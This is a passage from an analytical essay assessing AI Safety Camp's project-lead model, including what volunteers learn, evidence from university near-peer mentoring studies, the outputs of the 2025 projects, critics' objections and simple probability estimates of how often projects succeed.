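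Two other accounts come from the 2022 edition, which was mentor-led, so they don't show what a volunteer learns from a junior lead. Bushnaq guesses that without that edition he would have started work in AI safety at least a year later. He continued the same research for another two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research. Another participant enjoyed the edition and learned a fair amount, but got more out of MATS, which is full-time and in person.

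Steiner, who interviewed participants in early 2022 about still earlier editions, had expected learning to account for about 15% of the camp's value. After the interviews, he attributed 35% to people testing whether the work suited them and 30% to their gaining evidence of their ability that they could show others. Participants often valued what they had learned about themselves, rather than about AI. Some had decided that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner reasonably counted as a success. These percentages are only one person's impressions, but Mir's account fits them well.

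The least favourable account is still the second-hand one from the 2023 participant who thought that other uses of the time would have taught more. That is a stricter test than the one behind most of the favourable comments, since nearly everyone learns something in 140 hours. In the same time, someone could take an introductory course and try to replicate a small published experiment. Linsefors said she took the complaint seriously, but weighed it against regular reports from alumni of how useful AISC had been. During the later fundraiser, she argued that even a sub-optimal project improves many people's skills and reasoning more than being left to themselves. That probably depends on what they would do alone, since a disciplined student with a reading list may well learn more without a project, but someone who has been meaning to start for a year may learn nothing.

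Leong thought newcomers would develop a better sense of what makes research matter if AISC insisted that every project have a strong theory of change. Linsefors replied that AISC already requires one that makes sense. That is a low standard, and a volunteer who spends three months on a weak theory may come to see it as an example of good argument. Ellen valued people with a security mindset, roughly the habit of looking for ways a plan could go wrong, but was unsure how much the camp had helped people to think like that.

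Volunteers can also draw the wrong lesson from a badly run project. *Reflection on First (Likely) Publication* (alexanderakm, 2025) describes, without naming a programme, a first AI safety project in which nobody knew what the others were doing and almost all the work happened in the last week of two months. The writer still reports learning "a ton", including that scientists are much less orderly than they had imagined. Some of that disorder is typical of research and some is poor coordination, but a newcomer can't easily tell them apart after one project.

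### Near-peer mentoring in university laboratories

University laboratories have long relied on near-peer mentoring, guidance from someone only a few years or one career stage ahead. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students reported learning their experimental techniques mainly from more senior students or from postdocs, researchers who have recently finished a doctorate.

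*Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) followed 336 students who started biology doctorates at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year the students submitted a piece of research writing they had done alone, such as a draft paper. Two raters scored each piece blind on twelve skills, including experimental design, the use of controls and noticing other explanations for a result. The students also reported who in their laboratory took part in which activities.

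Postdocs' participation in laboratory discussions predicted whether students improved. Having postdocs in the laboratory made no detectable difference by itself, and professors' mentoring and laboratory activity did not predict improvement. Students whose postdocs joined the discussions had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily over four years (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1). The paper describes this as being 4.2 times as likely, but odds are not probabilities. If 20% of students without such postdocs improved steadily, 4.2 times the odds would mean that about 51% of students with them did, or two and a half times the share, with a confidence interval from 28% to 74%.

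The study also looked at progress from one year to the next. Between the third and fourth years, the odds of moving up to a higher skill group, or staying in the top one, were 5.1 times as high when postdocs joined in and 4.5 times as high when senior students did. These ratios are uncertain because only 7% of students, about 20 people, made such progress between those years, and 57% of the writing scores were missing by the fourth year. The researchers also tested 78 possible predictors against three measures of progress, so about a dozen tests would come out positive by chance at the usual threshold. They corrected for this, but the intervals are very wide.

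Professors may still matter. Every student in a laboratory had one, and professors usually choose the postdocs and set the direction of the research. There may have been too little variation between professors to detect an effect.

This is partly encouraging for AISC, because a lead doesn't need to be a famous researcher to join discussions every week. But postdocs have already finished a doctorate, and an AISC lead who is one year into theirs would have been one of the learners in this study.

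Feldon and colleagues also found that just over half of the students stayed level or got slightly worse over the four years, while about 35% improved steadily. If full-time research in a university laboratory so often fails to improve the skills these raters scored, fourteen weeks at ten hours a week can't be enough by itself. A short project might still teach a beginner a lot quickly, but this would need to be tested.

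The paper suggests that postdocs may also benefit from mentoring others. In earlier research, graduate students who both taught and did research improved their research methods more than those who only did research. A lead who has to explain a method to four newcomers may likewise come to understand it better. This is one of the more plausible ways leading could build research skill, although Feldon and colleagues did not measure it in the postdocs.

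### When the professor is out of reach

Undergraduates in laboratories are a closer match for AISC's newcomers, and some of them never deal directly with the professor. *A Social Capital Perspective on the Mentoring of Undergraduate Life Science Researchers* (2016) compared these students with those who did. Aikens and colleagues extended the comparison in *Race and Gender Differences in Undergraduate Research Mentoring Structures and Research Outcomes* (2017), which surveyed 842 undergraduates at more than 50 universities. All of them worked with a graduate student or postdoc. Of the 680 in the main analysis, 443 also dealt directly with the professor and 237 did not.

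The survey measured how strongly students felt they belonged in science, on a scale from one to five. Students also reported their most impressive research product, from nothing to a co-authored manuscript, and whether the experience had made them more interested in doing a doctorate. Those in direct contact with the professor did better on all three. Men's odds of having this contact were about 1.7 times women's, which partly explained women's lower results. The gap in belonging was small, at 4.14 for men and 4.04 for women. Women got on with their professors about as well as men did but met them less often.

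Joshi, Aikens and Dolan (2019) found that students who worked only with a professor reported similar confidence, identity as scientists and research output to those who worked with both a professor and a near-peer mentor. Students without direct contact with a professor reported less of each. Students who worked directly with both reported higher gains in thinking and working like a scientist. Near-peers therefore seem to add something professors don't provide, but they don't fully replace professors. Unlike the earlier analysis, this one found no link between the mentoring arrangement and students' career intentions.

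These results seem to conflict with Feldon's, but the studies measured different things. Raters scored the doctoral students' writing, while the undergraduates mostly described themselves. A third of the undergraduates in the 2017 analysis had no direct contact with a professor, which makes a lack of contact much easier to study. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because professors may talk more to students who are already doing well. Aikens and colleagues mention that previous research experience could lead to both more contact and better outcomes.

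Even the 237 undergraduates who had no contact with the professor had a mentor who reported to one. Most AISC teams have no one who reports to a professor, so none of these groups closely resembles them. If the pattern extended to AISC volunteers, they would learn less than those 237 students, especially as they meet online for a few hours a week. But many volunteers are older than undergraduates, and some have had whole careers, so they may need less guidance on everything except the research itself.

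The quality of the near-peer mentor also matters. The US National Academies note that graduate students and postdocs who are new to mentoring vary in their ability to guide undergraduates and their commitment to doing so. AISC leads surely vary at least as much, and a volunteer with a poor lead usually has no professor to turn to instead.

### Why testimony can't settle the question

Capable people are more likely to apply to lead, and the organisers choose among them. If thirty people lead in one edition and ten of them would have run research teams anyway, AISC could point to ten impressive careers even if leading taught them nothing. Those ten would probably also be the most willing to write about the experience. Asking them how much AISC helped doesn't solve this, because they can't know what would have happened without it. Gil, Bushnaq and Hepburn estimate that they would have started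 a year or more later, but these are honest guesses about when they would have found work, not about how much better they became at it.

People with bad experiences are also less likely to comment. Some projects in the 2024 edition never finished, but none of the leads who commented on the fundraiser describes leading one that collapsed. A lead whose team fell apart may have learned a great deal about hiring, or may have decided they were no good at research and left, but either way is unlikely to write to donors about it. Favourable comments also get repeated. Ellen told Gil that he was adding Gil's comment to a list of anecdotes about the programme's impact and quoting it on the fundraising page. This is normal fundraising, but it may make good experiences look more common than they are.

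University research has the same problem. The undergraduates in *Research mentoring and scientist identity* came from a research conference where most were presenting, and the paper warns that they were probably more motivated and successful than average. They also tended to rate their mentors very favourably. *Undergraduate research experiences* (Linn, Palmer and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the evidence on undergraduate research programmes and found that most students rated them highly but that no one had documented specific benefits.

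AISC could find out more about what participants learn by comparing them with people who nearly got in. Each lead could name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for the last place on the team and choose between them by coin toss. A year later, both applicants would write a short plan for an unfamiliar project, and reviewers who didn't know which of them had taken part would score the plans. With as many teams as in 2025, one edition would give 31 people in each group, enough to detect a fairly large difference in skill but not a small one. For leads, the organisers could compare applicants just above and just below the bar for admission, though with about 50 applicants a year they would need several editions to learn much.

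## How good the projects are and how much they vary

In September 2025, a little over four months after its 2025 edition ended, AI Safety Camp published a list of 27 projects and what each had produced. For the 2026 edition, which ended in April, it announced the projects in advance but doesn't seem to have published a similar list of results.

### What the 2025 teams produced

The table counts each 2025 project once, by its most substantial output, with the lead's name in brackets. A paper outranks a post or report, which outranks a tool. Nearly every team also gave a short talk, which counts only if the team produced little else.

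| Main output | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 4 | Bayesian reasoning (Imran), punctuation and reasoning (Chauhan), trust (Demski), representation engineering (Bartoszcze) |
| Post, report, proposal or poster | 9 | growing PauseAI (Gerrby), a pause button (Meindertsma), simulators (Petillo), limits to control (Ellen), time-series models (Slepukhin), model features (Ayonrinde), planning (Rigg), deception probes (Raval), human values (Pihlakas) |
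| Tool, code or dataset | 4 | jailbreaks (Cruz), automated safety research (Agarwal), AI interfaces (Kulshrestha and Buchanan), AI rights (Lozhevych) |
| Campaign | 1 | Stop AI (van der Velde) |
| Web pages or files of unstated type | 5 | wise advisers (Leong), virtuous AI (Mizumoto), oversight of agents (Watson), pattern learning (J. Mayer), factored space models (M. Mayer) |
| Only a talk, slides or a sign-up form | 4 | liability course (Mir), scientific reasoning (Syntax), brain signals (Short), quantilizers (Kolb) |

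These figures may make the edition look better than it was. AI Safety Camp counted 32 projects for 2025 in its fundraiser and 31 teams in its later statistics, so four or five projects are missing from the list. If the missing teams produced nothing public, about one team in eight wrote a paper. On the other hand, some teams hadn't finished. Mizumoto's team hoped to publish at least three papers, and Mir's team was still collecting names of people interested in its course on legal liability for AI.

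The type of output a team lists doesn't show how good its work was. Kolb's team listed only a talk, yet its quantilizers had beaten a serious baseline. Bartoszcze's project was called "Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World", but its paper is a survey of representation engineering, a family of methods for finding and editing concepts such as honesty inside a model. The survey may well be useful, but it doesn't evaluate how safely models behave in different languages. Agarwal's team counts as having produced only a tool, but part of its code is now in the official repository of Sakana's AI Scientist, so presumably somebody outside AISC thought it worth having.

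Nor do all four papers reflect the work of little-known leads, since one of them is Demski's.

### A paper, an organisation and a missed plan

Imran's team asked whether more capable language models change their beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a model considers one hypothesis twice as probable as another, then reads evidence that is three times as probable under the first as under the second. It should now consider the first hypothesis six times as probable as the second. The team built a dataset to test this and defined a score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, that measures how consistently a model's beliefs follow the theorem.

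The team scored models from five families, using versions trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as assistants. It then compared the scores with each model's size, amount of training data and results on common benchmarks. According to AI Safety Camp, the larger and more capable models were more coherent.

This was a sensible project for a part-time team, because it could test existing models without training any. The result is harder to interpret, because model size, training data and benchmark results tend to rise together and it is difficult to say which of them matters. A coherent model also isn't necessarily accurate, since one that starts with absurd beliefs can update them perfectly and still be badly wrong. The team thought its findings had important implications for governing language models, but the link to reducing risk is less obvious than in Imran's original plan to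 study models exploiting flaws in their training rewards.

The lead model's biggest success so far is probably AI Standards Lab. It grew out of a 2023 project led by Koen Holtman, whose seven team members included Gil. The EU was then preparing its AI Act, which would require companies to show that they had measures to manage the risks of certain high-risk systems before deploying them. The Act left the details of those measures to technical standards, which a European committee called JTC21 was writing.

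Holtman's team turned ideas from academic research into draft text for the standards, mostly on managing the risks of general-purpose AI. They wrote in the format the committee needed and stayed within the Act's legal scope. Holtman and some of the team's outside collaborators sat on the committee, so they could propose the text themselves. AI Safety Camp reported in its summaries of the 2023 projects that the work would continue until the end of that year and take on new contributors.

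The project went on to receive $594,000 in grants, according to a later AI Safety Camp fundraiser. Gil wrote there that without it the EU standards would be "a lot weaker". Another member of the 2023 team, commenting on an earlier appeal for the camp, thought the organisation would never have started without the camp. Both were insiders, and neither named a passage that had made it into a standard. The grants are better evidence because several funders separately decided that the work deserved their money.

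But Holtman was an experienced lead. A newcomer with the same plan would have had no seat on the committee and might have written good drafts that nobody adopted. So AI Standards Lab is strong evidence for letting anyone propose a project, but much weaker evidence for letting beginners run one.

Gillen's 2023 project on quantilizers fell short of its plan. It started from the intuition that an AI system unsure of its goal shouldn't pursue that goal too hard. When a system scores a thousand options with some random error in each score, the top option probably owes its place partly to a lucky error, so it will tend to turn out worse than it looked. Researchers call this Goodhart's curse. The team meant to develop variations on the quantilizer to deal with such problems.

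The project found that uncertainty alone is no reason to hold back. A system that knows how large the errors in its scores tend to be can lower the scores accordingly and then take the best option. The argument for holding back works only if the system's beliefs about its goal are wrong, for example because it greatly underestimates the errors. This usefully clarifies the project's original idea, but it is still some way from a new algorithm, and the team spent part of its time on unrelated questions.

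The team's write-up, known as the soft-optimisation post, is one of the few AISC outputs that an outside researcher has publicly compared with other work. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Thomas Kwa judged it slightly lower in quality and volume than a related post of Kwa's own, which had taken nine person-weeks. Kwa estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks, plus some of Gillen's time. A team member replied that the figure was closer to 12 to 15, and that the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject.

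Even by the team member's figure, the project took a third to two-thirds more time than Kwa's and produced a slightly weaker result. That is respectable for part-time beginners, but inefficient if the research is the only goal. The comparison is also not ideal, because Kwa was judging the post against Kwa's own work.

### The critics' case and the replies

Kwa, who had compared AISC unfavourably with MATS, also asked whether anyone had written the case against funding AISC. Nobody had written it in full, but several people gave parts of it.

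Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, assessed AISC for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. In a comment that a reader copied into *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, he recalled assessing what he thought was the 2023 edition. He looked mostly at the project leads and their teams because the new format depended on them so heavily. Almost none of the leads or research directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. The leads also seemed to him much worse than in earlier years, so he didn't think AISC's good record reliably showed how well it would do in the future.

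He was also the evaluator behind the second-hand remark about the 2024 projects that the organisers had been passing on to donors. His fuller comment is the most serious criticism of project quality, because he had read the proposals to decide on a grant and had liked the earlier camps. But he was judging plans and people before the work began, and the projects may have gone better than he expected.

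Linsefors responded a year later in the comments on AI Safety Camp's fundraiser. She wrote that Habryka's view was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of others' work in the field. She suspected that the change of format had led him to look harder at individual projects. She wasn't surprised that someone would dislike most of the list, but she expected people to disagree a lot about which projects were good.

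AISC could easily test that prediction by asking five experienced researchers to independently pick the five weakest projects in an edition. If they mostly chose the same ones, the organisers should probably have rejected those projects. If their choices barely overlapped, Linsefors would have a much better argument for a low bar.

Kwa complained more specifically that AISC's fundraising page listed only two papers from 2022 or later, one in what Kwa called a second-tier journal and one at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the 2024 discussion, Bushnaq replied that the page listed only eight papers since the first camp in 2018, so the rate hadn't fallen much. He was right, since going from six papers in four years to two in the next two years is a drop from 1.5 a year to one, which could easily be chance. But the rate had always been low.

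Linsefors replied that the list covered only papers directly from camp projects, and that many alumni had published a lot since. Ellen said the organisers didn't aim for selective journals or conferences. He pointed to about 50 research outputs from past camps and asked people to count forum posts as well as papers. He still accepted papers as part of a rough check, and said a relative fall in papers, grants and jobs in later editions would have worried him.

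Kwa disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and good enough, at least in areas that other scientists already care about. Interpretability was becoming one of those areas. Kwa had the better argument, because an AISC team usually has no senior researcher checking its work and so needs reviewers more than most teams do. AISC grouped five of the 2025 projects under interpretability, and only Chauhan's listed a paper, although Raval's team had submitted one to a workshop.

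Chauhan's paper is an example of where reviewers could help. The team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks across several of its layers, a DeepSeek model does so in only one layer, and Google's Gemma does not do so at all. A good reviewer would ask whether this surprising result depends on the team's method. The team had submitted the paper to AAAI, a large AI conference.

AISC seems to produce more papers than it used to, with four from the 2025 edition alone. This doesn't necessarily mean the typical project has improved, since that edition was much larger than the early ones and the 2025 list may be more complete than the old fundraising page.

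Kwa also worried that Ellen couldn't tell bad research from good, because Ellen had repeatedly shared Landry's writing on why advanced AI can't be controlled, which Kwa was 90% sure was crankery. Kwa accepted that Ellen might still have contributed a great deal to AISC's success.

Ellen replied in the 2024 discussion that critics were relying on reputation and first impressions instead of examining the argument. He added that Landry had received $170,000 from a funder and that Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument with Landry. Ellen also admitted that some of the posts weren't polished enough to share. The grant and the long conversation show that some people took the argument seriously, but not that it is sound.

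Linsefors replied that she and Ellen chose projects separately, that most projects were in Linsefors's stream, and that Ellen took only those aimed at stopping AI. This separation largely protected the technical projects from any weakness in Ellen's judgement, including in 2026, when Kralisch reviewed the technical proposals. Bushnaq added that the 2022 edition was excellent even though Ellen was posting similar material at the time.

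Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, noted that three of the four projects Ellen chose for the 2024 edition seemed to be about communication, politics or advocacy. Barnett feared they might make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless", and that newcomers might not realise how unusual some of the views behind them were. Instead of an attempt to start a coalition, for example, Barnett would have preferred a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data.

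Ellen replied that he had scoped each project carefully. One, for instance, would assess possible messages to the US Congress but not send them. He had hesitated over that project and let it go ahead only if the lead could recruit people with policy communication experience, which the lead did. Barnett was still fairly worried, but thought AISC was probably good on balance.

The organisers commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research, hoping it would answer some of these doubts. Both of the consultancy's directors had attended AISC. Holton and Yagudin disclose this in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* and add that the organisers could comment before publication. Holton, the main investigator, had no connection with the camp. Kwa objected that the assessment wasn't independent and that it counted new researchers instead of estimating the value of their research. Ellen agreed that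 readers should be somewhat sceptical of it. A count of new researchers is also weak evidence of how good the projects were.

### Lead-proposed and mentor-proposed projects

Bushnaq, who works at Apollo Research, made the only direct comparison between projects proposed by leads and those proposed by established mentors. In the 2024 discussion, he wrote that that year's projects didn't seem any worse on average than those in his own 2022 edition, which impressed and surprised him.

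This is very weak evidence. By his own account, he had looked only briefly at the 2024 projects and paid little attention to the 2023 edition. The 2024 teams had only just started, so he can't have been comparing finished work. He was also a grateful alumnus and a donor. His surprise makes the comparison slightly more credible, since he had evidently expected the new projects to be worse. At most, the comparison suggests that the plans didn't look obviously bad to a competent researcher.

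Marius Hobbhahn, who also took part in the 2022 edition and later co-founded Apollo Research, compared AISC with MATS instead. Hobbhahn thought AISC's projects were of lower quality and its participants more junior, but that it was about fifty times cheaper and well worth continuing. Linsefors, the organiser, said this seemed correct to her. Both therefore agreed with the critics that the average project was weaker than at MATS, but disagreed with them about whether that was a reason to stop funding AISC.

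Follow-up grants allow a rough comparison between editions. In its fundraiser, AI Safety Camp listed grants to two projects from the 2022 online edition, which had mentors, and three from the 2023 and 2024 editions, which had leads.

| Editions | Teams | Teams with follow-up grants | Total | Average per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 online | 13 | 2 | $135,000 | $10,400 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 45 | 3 | $614,000 | $13,600 |
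| 2023 and 2024 without Holtman's project | 44 | 2 | $20,000 | $450 |

The average is higher under the lead model, but nearly all of the money went to one team, and a smaller share of teams received any (7% compared with 15%). One would expect this if opening the programme to more leads had lowered the quality of the typical project but still let in the occasional excellent one.

There are other explanations. Linsefors wrote that money had been scarcer throughout AI safety since the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded much of the field. The 2024 teams had also had less than a year to find grants. With so few grants, one more success or failure would change the comparison. A better test would have researchers score the final write-ups from both kinds of edition without knowing which was which, and would count cancelled projects as failures.

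### What variation means for a funder and a volunteer

Suppose each of 27 projects has a 10% chance of a strong result, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets a strong result is 1 − 0.9^27, or about 94%, but a volunteer on any one team still has a 90% chance of not getting one. The 10% chance and the projects' independence are assumptions, and the 94% figure depends heavily on both.

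If a strong result means something like AI Standards Lab, 10% is too high. Only one of the 45 teams in 2023 and 2024, or about 2%, produced such a result. At that rate, an edition of 27 projects has roughly a 45% chance of producing at least one, and a funder who pays for three editions has about an 84% chance of seeing at least one.

The projects probably aren't independent, because the same two or three organisers admit all of them. Suppose the organisers choose well in half of all editions, giving each project an 18% chance of a strong result, and badly in the other half, giving each only 2%. A volunteer who doesn't know which kind of edition they have joined still has a 10% chance of being on a project with a strong result, but the chance that an edition produces at least one falls from 94%, if projects were independent, to about 71%.

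A funder can therefore reasonably support a set of projects even if most of them will achieve little. At $2,440 each in organisers' pay, 27 projects cost about $66,000, which one very good project could easily justify. Funders can also wait for early results before paying for more, as they did with Holtman's project, so that they risk large sums only on projects that are going well.

Volunteers can't spread their risk like this. Each has one project and about 140 hours. On the original assumptions, even someone who joined three editions would have only a 27% chance of being on at least one successful team. What volunteers learn may make up for a weak result, but a project in which nothing works and nobody knows why is a bad way to spend three months. Volunteers should therefore want the worst projects to improve, even if the best ones don't.

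Funders also need to worry about the worst projects if those could do harm. A failed experiment mostly wastes its team's time, but a campaign that makes concern about AI look foolish could set back people who had nothing to do with it. Funding such a campaign risks more than the grant, so Barnett's criticism matters even to someone who accepts that most projects will fail.

Stricter admission could help volunteers with little loss to funders. Suppose nine of the 27 projects have no chance of a strong result and the other 18 have a 15% chance each. Rejecting the nine would raise a volunteer's average chance from 10% to 15% and leave the expected number of strong results unchanged. But with five members to a team, about 45 people would lose their places, and some of them would have learned a lot even from a hopeless project. The organisers would also have to know which nine to reject. Linsefors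 expects people to disagree about that, and an unusual project that most reviewers would drop might be the one that succeeds.

Volunteers can still improve their odds by asking who will use a project's output and how it will reach them. Holtman, as a lead in 2023, could have answered that the drafts were for a committee he already sat on.
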